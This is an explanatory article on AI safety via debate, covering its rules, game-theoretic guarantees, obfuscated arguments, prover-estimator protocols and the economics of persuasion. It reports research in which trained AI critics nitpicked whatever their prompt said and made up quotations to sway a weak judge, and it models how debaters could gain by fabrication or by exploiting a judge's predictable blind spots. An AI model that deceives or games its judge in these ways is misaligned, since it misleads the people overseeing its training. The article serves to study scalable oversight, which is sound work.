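# Do debate games train AI systems to give human judges useful information?

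## How a debate game works, and why winning is not the same as informing

Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two systems argue about a question, a judge reads the argument and picks a winner, and training makes each system better at winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Irving and colleagues started from a limit of ordinary human feedback. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once the model has much more knowledge than the rater, the rater misses subtle flaws and rewards flawed answers. A second model might point out a flaw, but it might also invent one, so the first model needs a chance to reply, and the exchange continues until the dispute comes down to something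 the judge can decide. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score at the end.

### The rules

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
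4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent maximises its own chance of winning.

The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply can overturn the judge's view, so the debate should end only when one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The exchange follows a single line of dispute rather than listing every beach and temperature, and Alice would lose if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through. The hope is that a short exchange can substitute for the enormous tree of possible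 arguments, because at every step a strong opponent has picked the most damaging reply it could find.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, not as a product in which a user watches two chatbots argue. The verdicts supply the reward, and training on many debates gradually adjusts the model's weights. In deployment the game can stop after step 2, so the user sees an answer and no debate. Because human time is expensive, the proposal allows a model that predicts human verdicts to judge some of the training debates. In many recent experiments the judge is a weaker language model, which researchers usually keep fixed while the debaters learn.

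Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false answer has to survive every objection, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim holds, lying loses, and they hope that training will settle into a Nash equilibrium (a state where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone) in which both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They prove a theorem about what perfect players could decide before an idealised judge, but they treat the central claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. When OpenAI announced *AI safety via debate* (2018), it also cautioned that it saw no guarantee that agents would play optimally or make correct statements, and that humans might be poor judges.

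### The instruction and the payoff

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is the agent who said "the most useful true thing". But the debater's reward depends only on the judge's verdict. A judge who always recognised the most useful true thing would reward debaters for saying it, but such a judge wouldn't need a debate. A real judge makes mistakes, and each mistake rewards a debater who didn't say the most useful true thing. If the mistakes follow a pattern, training can teach a debater to win by exploiting it instead of by being right. Researchers call this judge hacking.

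The gap is easy to see in the formal model that Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built. In its simplest version the answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1, and the judge ends the debate with an estimate f̂. A debater who answered a₁ against an opponent who answered a₂ receives

u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

so a debater gains by being closer than its opponent to what the judge ends up believing. The truth does not appear in the formula. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that the true value is 0.9 and the debate leaves the judge at 0.4. A debater who answered 0.4 then beats one who answered 0.9, by half a point. Kovařík and Carey measure the usefulness of the game separately, as "debate error", the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

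*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, offers some evidence on whether telling debaters to be honest is enough. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. One model played both the solver, which answered a mathematics problem, and the critic, which commented on the answer. A weaker judge then voted eight times, and the critic received a reward of 1 − r, where r was the solver's share of the votes. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws. Another told it to make the strongest case against the solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By late training it rarely did, and it nitpicked in the same way under both prompts.

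The reward also overrode a prompt that told the solver to give wrong answers. Training brought the solver's accuracy back to about the same peak as in ordinary runs. The prompt seems to set how a debater behaves at first, before the verdicts determine what it learns.

Irving and colleagues admit that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous, and they considered rewarding both agents whenever both act honestly. But nobody can define honesty for the training process in advance, and two agents that are both rewarded for appearing honest could agree on a consistent set of lies. The game has to stay adversarial because its only protection against such lies is that each agent gains by exposing the other's.

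### Variants and comparison conditions

Experimenters have changed the game in several ways, and the changes affect what a result can show.

In an *assigned-side debate*, the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, randomly assigned the debaters two candidate answers, one of them correct. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, set up the same contest between language models. Both studies also used an *information asymmetry*, meaning the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Assigning sides ensures that the debaters disagree and that one of them must lie, which is convenient for testing the central claim. In the original game, however, no one has to lie and both agents may defend the same answer.

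In a debate between a *proposer* and a *critic*, the proposer gives a single answer and the critic comments on it or attacks it. In longer versions, the proposer then replies. Some designs give the critic much more freedom than others. In the DeepMind runs, the critic gained whenever the judge rejected the answer, whether or not the rejection was correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic could agree with the proposer.

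To find out whether the opponent adds anything, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues to the judge unopposed. Khan and colleagues, and Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, have the adviser defend the wrong answer half of the time. Elasky and colleagues object that this makes consultancy look artificially weak, and a simple calculation supports them. If a model gets 80% of questions right and the judge believes everything it says, the judge will be right 80% of the time when the model defends its own answers, but 50% of the time when a coin flip picks the side. Elasky and colleagues therefore use open consultancy, where the adviser defends the answer it came up with. The training equivalent is the *single-player baseline*, a run in which the judge rewards one model directly,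 without a critic.

Two methods push debaters toward winning. In *self-play*, a model debates copies of itself, and training updates its weights based on the judge's verdicts. The two sides stay about equally strong, so each faces a harder opponent as the model improves. In *best-of-N*, the model produces N candidate arguments or answers, and the experimenter keeps the one that the judge, or another model standing in for the judge, scores highest. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) uses best-of-N as a substitute for training that takes less compute. This shows which outputs a judge's preferences would favour on a given question, but because the weights don't change, the model can't learn a trick on one question and reuse it on the next, as a trained model could.

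### Three measures of usefulness

Training uses only the win rate, which is how often the judge picks a given debater. Khan and colleagues use it as their measure of persuasiveness, and it can be computed without knowing the right answer. Usefulness is harder to measure because researchers have to work with questions whose answers they already know, and they have at least three things to count.

*Judge accuracy* is how often the verdict is correct. It means little without a comparison, because the judge may have known the answer anyway. Khan and colleagues therefore also test "naive" judges, who see the question and the candidate answers but no debate. Accuracy can also mislead when most answers are correct or most are incorrect. If 90% of the proposer's answers are correct, a judge who approves everything scores 90%. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which scores the judge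 separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two, and Kenton and colleagues use a correlation between verdict and truth.

A second measure is how the judge's belief changes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge, before and after the debate, which of two statements was correct and how confident they were. The share of human judges who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is no detectable change. Asking the same person twice separates judges whom the debate corrected from those who were right all along, and also identifies those who were talked out of a right answer. The confidence ratings also show changes that judge accuracy does not measure. A judge whose confidence in the truth rises from 10% to 45% has learned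 a great deal but still gives the wrong verdict, while a drop from 70% to 51% leaves the verdict correct even though the judge is now less sure of the truth.

*Proposal accuracy* is how often the proposer's own answer is correct, regardless of the judge's decision. Improving it is arguably the purpose of debate training, because a deployed system can give its answer without a debate. The measure doesn't apply when debaters are assigned sides, because the experimenter chose the answers.

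The proposer's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse. Suppose the critic attacks answers so effectively that the judge accepts only 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of the proposals are correct, the judge's verdicts are right 35% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95), whereas approving everything would be right 80% of the time. Yet a correct answer still earns the proposer four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the proposer keeps learning to be correct. Arcadia Alignment make the general point that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a concurrent project by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the proposer's accuracy increased while the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques.

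A proposer can also win more often while becoming less accurate. This happened in a test on ten programming problems with no critic, when Arcadia Alignment selected the solutions that a judge liked best.

### When a fabrication pays

Whether a debater does better by informing or by deceiving depends on what happens after it speaks, and a second invented example shows how. A debater is defending a wrong answer. The judge rules for the truth with a probability equal to the judge's final confidence in it, so the debater gains from every point of confidence it removes. It has two moves. It can make a true but selective point, leaving out whatever would put the point in context, and after the opponent has answered, the judge is 40% confident in the truth. Or it can fabricate something, a quotation perhaps. If the fabrication stands, the judge's confidence falls to 30%. If the opponent refutes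 it to the judge's satisfaction, the debater loses credit and confidence in the truth rises to 80%. With q as the chance of a successful refutation, the fabrication leaves the judge on average at

0.3(1 − q) + 0.8q = 0.3 + 0.5q

which equals 0.4 when q is 0.2. Fabrication pays only if refutation succeeds less than 20% of the time.

That probability depends on both the opponent and the judge. The opponent has to notice the fabrication and explain what is wrong with it, and the judge has to believe the explanation. If the opponent catches half of all fabrications and the judge accepts 40% of the refutations, q is 0.2. Even if the opponent catches every fabrication, a debater still gains by lying when the judge accepts only one refutation in ten. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their analysis because, they argue, a lie is a bad move if the opponent can point it out and the judge can then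 test and penalise it. Neither part of that condition held reliably in one of the DeepMind set-ups, where the judge could not reason at length and the critic spoke last. The critic began making up quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving the solver a final reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, though the critic's behaviour changed little.

The debater's incentive to fabricate also depends on the form of the verdict. Suppose the judge rules for whichever answer seems more likely. At 40%, the selective point now wins every time, so fabricating would be a needless risk. But if the best selective point left the judge at 55%, it would lose every time, and the debater would have reason to fabricate at any q below 1. Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem from Go, where a player who is behind starts a risky fight because only winning counts. They suggest that the judge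 could give graded scores instead. In the 55% case, the debater would then have reason to fabricate only if q were below 0.5.

Better refutation of lies helps only up to a point. In the first version of the example, with the selective point at 40%, the debater switches to selective truth once q passes 0.2, and the judge stays at 40% however good the opponent gets at exposing lies. If the judge started at 50%, the debate has moved them away from the truth, even though nobody said anything false except the wrong answer itself.

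## When game theory predicts that honest debaters win

A debater never gains by making something up if the opponent always finds the fabrication and the judge always accepts the refutation. Irving and colleagues proved their theorem for this best case. They replaced the human judge with a simple program that makes no mistakes, gave both debaters unlimited computing power, and asked which questions the game could then settle.

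### What perfect debaters can settle

The program has to run in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists usually treat this as "fast enough to use". Working alone, such a judge can answer only what it can compute itself, a class of problems called P. If an adviser can give it a solution to check, it can also answer problems in the class NP. Large Sudoku puzzles are an example, because a completed grid is easy to check even when it is hard to find.

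An opponent takes the judge further. Suppose Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and the judge H rules on the question q after hearing both. Alice can force a win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that some statement x survives every possible reply y. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formulas cover PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in turn-limited Go is in PSPACE. So is simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as a description of its state stays small.

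The proof is two lines long because complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a formula of this kind. The debaters' moves fill in the variables, and the judge checks the result. But the proof shows only that for each problem there is some polynomial-time judge before whom optimal play gives the right answer, and the theorist may design that judge to fit the problem. Nobody can design a human judge this way, and Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as "analogies only".

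### Counting primes by halves

Their clearest example is counting the prime numbers up to n bits long. Testing one number is quick, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to test, and even the best known counting method takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. A small case shows how debate avoids this work. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. The rules make her give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false, and Bob points out a false one. Alice then has to split that count in the same way.

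| Range in dispute | True counts for the two halves | Alice's counts | Half that Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. The judge has done four small additions and tested one number. A range covering numbers of up to 100 bits holds about 10³⁰ of them, but the debate needs only 100 halvings. If Alice had given the true total, Bob would have had no false half to name and would have lost whichever half he chose.

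Suppose Alice does tell the truth, Bob leads the debate to 13, and the judge confirms that 13 is prime. On its own, this is almost no evidence that there are six primes below 16. It counts as evidence only because Bob chose the path. He knew which halves were false and would have won by naming any of them, but the best he could do was 13. Irving and colleagues therefore think that one line of argument can stand for a whole tree. It also means that a verdict can be perfectly reliable while the judge learns very little about the subject, because the judge is trusting Bob's search.

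That trust depends on three conditions. Bob must play optimally, which here means knowing how many primes lie in each half, something the judge could not work out. The judge must be right about the last number. And the dispute must narrow to something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out, for example, that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

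### When neither debater can find the flaw

The game stops working if Bob can't count, because he can be quite sure that Alice's total is wrong and still lose. Alice can put her whole error in one half each time, so Bob has to guess which half contains it, with a one-in-two chance of being right at each halving. With 20-bit numbers, he reaches the false claim about once in a million debates.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described the same problem in tests with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. Barnes and Christiano had already fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For instance, they let a debater question a saved copy of their opponent, so that the opponent couldn't make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument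 with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, an enormous number that is known to have smaller factors, though nobody knows how to find them in practice. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but cannot say which, because anyone who could reliably tell would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest side's proof contains an error somewhere. If the judge checks a step at random, the honest argument always holds up and the dishonest one almost always does.

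Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain why factoring is so much harder than following its proof. The physics arguments worried them more. In their recipe for such arguments, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, argues for the subclaim as an honest debater would, and repeats. After ten rounds of defending a wrong answer, about five subclaims will be false on average, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones.

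Rejecting every long argument doesn't work either, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano partly expanded two honest arguments, and one already had around 30 steps. For the honest side to win, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident at the end of a branch, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask. Confidence has to be this high because small doubts compound across steps. If 30 independent steps must all hold and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 74% confident in the conclusion (0.99³⁰). At 96% per step, that falls to 29%.

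They concluded that their earlier hope was "overly optimistic". If debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only what they could have verified with it. This reduces the complexity class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems where someone can write out a proof of reasonable length and a checker can test it with the help of random sampling. Experts know many things they could not write out in that way for a layperson.

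### Making the honest side's job possible

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the hidden steps by having one debater write out the entire argument in steps that people could judge. The opponent can work through the same steps and point to the first wrong one, and the judge checks only that step. The debater with the right answer does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays constant as the problem grows. In the paper's example, a human rater sees a small, fixed number of sentences from a legal contract, however long the contract is.

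The drawback is how much the model has to write. A model that produced a large piece of software would also have to explain how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The prime-counting debate was appealing because Alice never had to write out the whole tree. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores a different way to reduce the work by dropping the opponent, so that a single prover tries to convince the checker.

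Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the branching argument and changed who has to find the mistake.

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses a probability that she says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
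4. The debate moves to that subclaim and repeats, until it reaches something a person can judge.

In the RSA-2048 case, Bob no longer has to know which half is false. He can give both halves low or middling probabilities, and Alice has to pick one and show that it is too high or show that it is too low. She doesn't know where the factors are either, so she cannot gain on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists and doesn't need much more computation than Alice. They construct him by repeatedly playing Alice against herself.

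The same rule hurts some honest provers. Bob can defeat the 30-step argument by lowering the probability of each step by a percentage point or two, and Alice may be unable to show that any single estimate is unreasonable. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not have large effects on the conclusion. Alice needs only one stable way of breaking up her claim, but if she has none, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. They also had to correct their definition of stability, because an earlier preprint defined it through conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem.

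*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) expresses stability as a number that Bob can calculate. In its example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of catching her, without knowing anything about the papers. If she had claimed 50 out of 99, a single false entry would reverse the result, and Bob's chance could be as low as 1 in 50. Under the rules, Alice loses if Bob points out that her argument is this fragile.

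The number, which Li and colleagues write as ρ, comes from a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Roughly, 1/ρ is the chance of catching a lie that Bob can guarantee himself by sampling wisely. If Alice's argument has d levels and ρ is no higher than some limit at each, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least

1/ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie, so 200 debates would expose it about 96% of the time. By comparison, a full tree with 99 branches at each level has 970,299 endpoints.

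Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can consult but not analyse. For an argument whose steps must all be true, ρ equals the number of steps. In prime counting, if a total is correct only when the counts for both halves are correct, ρ is 2 at each halving and 2ⁿ after n halvings, which is no better than testing every number. So the example that makes debate look most powerful depends almost entirely on Bob being able to count.

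The protocol of Li and colleagues also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. In prover-estimator debate, for every dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, Bob has a strategy that beats hers on average across questions, but his winning strategy depends on hers. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg arrangement, in which one player commits and the other responds. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy on each individual question, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. They expect this to make training more stable, though they prove theorems and report no training runs.

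### A judge with predictable mistakes

Each of these protocols ends with a person answering a narrow question. Some random error in the answers is tolerable. In the example with ρ = 4, an honest Alice always wins before a perfect judge, and a dishonest one loses at least 1 debate in 64. If the judge errs at random 10% of the time, the gap between their win rates shrinks by a fifth but still favours honesty. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also extend their results to judges whose answers vary at random.

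Honest debaters can still lose if the judge's errors are predictable. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of narrow claims but always wrong about the other 1%, and Alice knows which they are. She chooses how to break up her argument, so she can make sure that the judge will accept every false claim in it. Even if Bob traces her error to a single narrow claim, the judge will still side with Alice. Asking the same judge again won't help, because the answer will be the same.

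Some evidence suggests that model judges err in a pattern. In one set of 982 debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, the judge got 16.9% of verdicts wrong, and in four-fifths of those errors it accepted a wrong answer. Random mistakes would be unlikely to produce this imbalance, but it does not prove that a debater could find and use particular blind spots.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata studied this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they showed that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. An example with invented numbers shows how diversity could help. If each judge is wrong about 10% of claims and their errors are independent, a majority of three judges is wrong about 2.8% of claims, and a majority of seven about 0.3%. If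 all the judges are wrong about the same claims, the error rate stays at 10% however many judges there are, which fits Voudouris and colleagues' prediction that majority voting would preserve shared biases.

Even 0.3% may be too much. An accuracy figure averages over claims, while a trained debater steers toward the claims where the jury fails. Voudouris and colleagues therefore argue, according to Carro and colleagues, that a jury should be judged by its worst performance on any claim a debater could steer it to. A diverse jury leaves the debater fewer such claims to exploit, but someone would still have to show that the debater cannot steer the jury to those that remain. That paper left open whether jurors should deliberate, how to weigh their confidence, and whether to mix people with AI models.

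### From an equilibrium to a trained model

In 2025 Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving set out what one would have to establish before relying on debate training. They framed this as a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. The argument requires that the agent has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game implies being mostly honest, that the agent doesn't become much less honest once deployed, and that the deployment can tolerate some errors. The theorems about honest equilibria address only the second requirement.

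*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes outer alignment from inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether we would like a model that pursued the training objective, and inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues it. A proof that honesty is the best strategy in a debate game helps with outer alignment, but it leaves open whether gradual adjustments to a model's weights will reach that strategy or get stuck on another strategy that earns high reward.

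Training can stall when neither debater tries the arguments that would beat the other. Each then looks unbeatable, and the win rate doesn't reveal the problem. The forum post *Can we trust the judge* describes a test that Buhl and colleagues suggested. Developers keep Alice's behaviour fixed and train Bob only to attack it, hoping that he finds objections that ordinary training missed. If he finds none, that is evidence that Alice's answers are sound, but its strength depends on how well Bob searched.

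The theorems also give the human judge a much easier job than most experiments do. In the theorems, the judge answers one small question, and the answer doesn't depend on who asks it or on anything said earlier in the debate. Li and colleagues add that people must be able to check that the subclaims settle the main claim. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues and of Carro and colleagues, the judge reads several rounds of prose from two debaters arguing to win, then decides the whole question. A theorem about the small question applies to debates like these only if judges can ignore the rest of the transcript and whatever they believed about the subject before the debate.

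## What changes when the judge is modelled as someone with beliefs

Every human judge comes to a debate with opinions, so a model of debate needs to represent them. The framework of Kovařík and Carey starts with a set of possible worlds and a prior, which gives each world a probability. The debaters know which world is the real one, while the judge knows only the prior. Each question is about the real world, and a function written τ measures how far an answer is from the truth. After the debaters have answered and argued, the judge can run one experiment, which narrows down the possible worlds. The judge then divides a reward between the debaters, and the answer of the debater who receives more becomes the outcome.

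Suppose the question is where to have dinner. Then a world is a full description of the restaurants and the diner's tastes, τ is how disappointed the diner would be with each choice, and an experiment might be comparing two menus.

Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always ends in a correct answer, in every world that the prior allows. This standard is strict because a debate fails it if even one equilibrium ends in a wrong answer. If optimal play can miss by at most ε, the debate is ε-truth-promoting. They also define a looser version that considers only the average error across worlds.

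### Debates made only of true facts

A feature debate is a debate game simplified enough to yield results. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. Each debater has N turns and can only use a turn to reveal the true value of one feature. The judge starts from the correct prior, updates it on every revealed feature, and rewards the debaters according to how close their answers are to the final estimate. The judge's one mistake is to treat the revealed features as if they were picked at random, when a debater chose each one in order to win.

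If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. If it depends on N + 1 features, the error in the worst world can be 1, the largest possible, and for some questions the average error is ½.

Debate can fail when the true answer takes more facts to establish than the false one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bridge is safe only if all 12 of its supports are sound, which they are, and that each debater can reveal ten facts. One debater reveals that ten of the supports are sound, and the other reveals only irrelevant facts about the paint and the traffic. A judge who initially gave each support a 50% chance of being sound is now only 25% confident that the bridge is safe, so a debater who answered "25%" beats one who correctly answered "safe".

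Other questions keep the judge in doubt until the last fact is revealed. If the question is whether a committee cast an odd number of yes votes, a judge who thinks each vote is equally likely to be yes or no is still at 50% when only one vote is unknown. A judge who expects almost everyone to vote no does even worse if everyone in fact voted yes. After each revealed yes, this judge is confident that there are no more yes votes, so the verdict switches between odd and even, and the debater who speaks last wins.

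A debater can also stall by making true statements. Kovařík and Carey build a question that includes an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. The judge ignores the problem until the losing debater reveals that it is real. The judge's estimate then drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. If the fix takes five facts to establish, the honest debater needs five turns to answer one true statement.

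The swinging verdict suggests checking a debate by running it again with the speaking order reversed. If the reversal moves the judge's final belief by δ under optimal play, the debate can be wrong by at least δ/2. But a debate can pass this check and still leave the judge badly wrong, as in the bridge debate, where reversing the order would change nothing.

Feature debates do better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has heard. Each debater's best strategy is to reveal their strongest facts, and the speaking order no longer matters. The remaining error depends on the facts each side had no time to reveal. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. The "yes" side has facts that multiply the odds in its favour by 8, 4, 2, 2 and 2, and the "no" side has facts that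 multiply the odds in its favour by 8 and 2. With two turns each, the judge ends at 32 to 16, or 67% for yes. All the facts together would give 256 to 16, or 94%. A short debate therefore favours the side whose case rests on a few strong points.

They also consider a judge who can absorb only a little at a time, so that each turn reveals one binary digit of one feature. Suppose the first feature accounts for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for a quarter, and so on. If the answer can vary by at most L across worlds, N rounds bring the error down to

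L / 2^⌊√N⌋

or about a thousandth of L after 100 rounds. Either debater can secure this alone by revealing the leading digits of the features that matter most. The result shows that a judge doesn't always need every relevant fact, provided that the facts left out can't matter much.

### Eleven facts and a silence

An invented example shows how much the judge loses by ignoring the debaters' motives. Of 11 yes-or-no facts, seven are yes and four are no, and the judge must decide which answer has the majority. The judge's prior is that each fact is an independent toss of a fair coin. One debater argues for yes and reveals only yes facts, the other argues for no and reveals only no facts, and either may pass.

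If each debater has three turns, the judge sees three facts that favour yes and three that favour no. Five facts remain hidden, and yes is correct only if at least three of them favour it, so the judge stays at 50%. Both debaters know the right answer, but under the feature-debate payoff each would do best to answer "50%".

With five turns each, the judge sees five yes and four no. Yes loses only if both hidden facts are no, a one-in-four chance, so a judge who considers only the revealed facts is 75% confident in yes. But the "no" debater passed on its last turn. A debater that knew all the facts and wanted to win would have revealed another no if there were one, so a judge who knows this about the debater can be certain that both hidden facts are yes.

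The difference is even larger when the "no" debater speaks alone, as in consultancy. It reveals four facts and stops. A judge who takes those facts at face value reasons that "yes" would need at least six of the seven hidden facts, and so becomes 94% confident in "no", the wrong answer.

| What happens | Confidence in yes, taking facts at face value | Confidence in yes, reasoning about the debaters |
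|---|---|---|
| Three turns each: 3 yes, 3 no | 50% | 50% |
| Five turns each: 5 yes, 4 no, then a pass | 75% | 100% |
| "No" adviser alone: 4 no, then a pass | 6% | 100% |

In this example, the debater has a model of the judge, which covers what the judge believes and which facts would change those beliefs. The judge also has a model of the debaters, which covers what they know and want, and so what the judge can infer from their choices and silences. In a feature debate, the debaters have a perfect model of the judge, but the judge has no model of the debaters.

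A good model of the debaters can make up for a bad prior. Suppose the judge wrongly thinks that each fact has only a 30% chance of being yes. A judge who takes the five-turn debate at face value now ends up at 51%, but one who draws the inference from the pass is still certain, because that inference doesn't use the prior.

The inference depends on the debater's competence. Suppose the judge thinks the "no" debater has a 20% chance of overlooking each no fact. The pass could now mean that there are four no facts and the debater found them all, or that there are five or six and it found four. After weighting each case by its prior probability, the judge should be only 74% confident in yes. That is about as confident as the judge who ignored motives, so even a modest doubt about the opponent's search removes almost all the confidence gained from the pass.

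Giving debaters better knowledge of the judge does not necessarily harm the judge. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigns that use personal data to decide what to disclose to whom. In the model, both these senders and the people who receive the information can benefit, depending partly on how much competition there is and how wary the receivers are. Debate experiments have gone further by giving debaters full access to the judge or telling them what the judge believes.

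### When rivalry brings everything out

Economists studied the judge's side of this problem long before anyone proposed AI debate. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers people who try to influence a decision by providing verifiable information. It shows that competition between them may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. For example, a judge who counts every undisclosed fact against the lone "no" adviser learns the truth without an opposing adviser.

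Competition isn't generally enough for a decision-maker who lacks that sophistication or knowledge. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for both. With seven turns each, the two debaters reveal all 11 facts, and even the judge who takes everything at face value gets the right answer.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, worked out what opposed interests need in order to have this effect. In their model, several senders choose at the same time what information to generate about the world, and everyone sees the results. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (ones without random choice) under these conditions:

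1. There are at least two senders, and all of them can provide the same information.
2. Whatever the others disclose, any sender can bring the total up to any more informative level that the senders could reach together.
3. The game is strictly zero-sum, so that no two levels of disclosure leave every sender indifferent.
4. Some level of disclosure is more informative than all the others.

If the senders stop short of full disclosure, disclosing everything would help one of them at another's expense, and the sender who gains can do it alone.

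A limit on turns breaks the second condition. In the 11-fact debate with three turns each, the debaters can reveal six facts between them, but neither can reveal more than three. The condition also fails when each side controls its own information. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two drug companies can each reveal how well their own drug works. If both disclose, each sells to 34% of the market, compared with 25% if neither does. But a company that discloses alone drops to 20% while its rival gets 40%, so neither discloses. If each company could also publish results about its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

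Debate also differs from this model because debaters know the facts first, whereas the senders choose what to investigate before anyone knows the results. This affects the third condition because, before the facts are known, the expected final belief of a judge who updates correctly equals the prior, however much the senders disclose. If the reward were the judge's final confidence, senders who didn't yet know the facts would therefore be indifferent between full disclosure and silence, and silence would also be an equilibrium.

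Gentzkow and Kamenica also warn that taking turns can lead both sides to withhold information, because each may fear what its own disclosure would lead the other to reveal. They assume that disclosure costs nothing and that nobody can drown out useful information with useless messages, as a stalling debater does. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosure is costly, one sender's disclosure can reduce another's incentive to disclose, and an extra sender can leave the receiver worse off.

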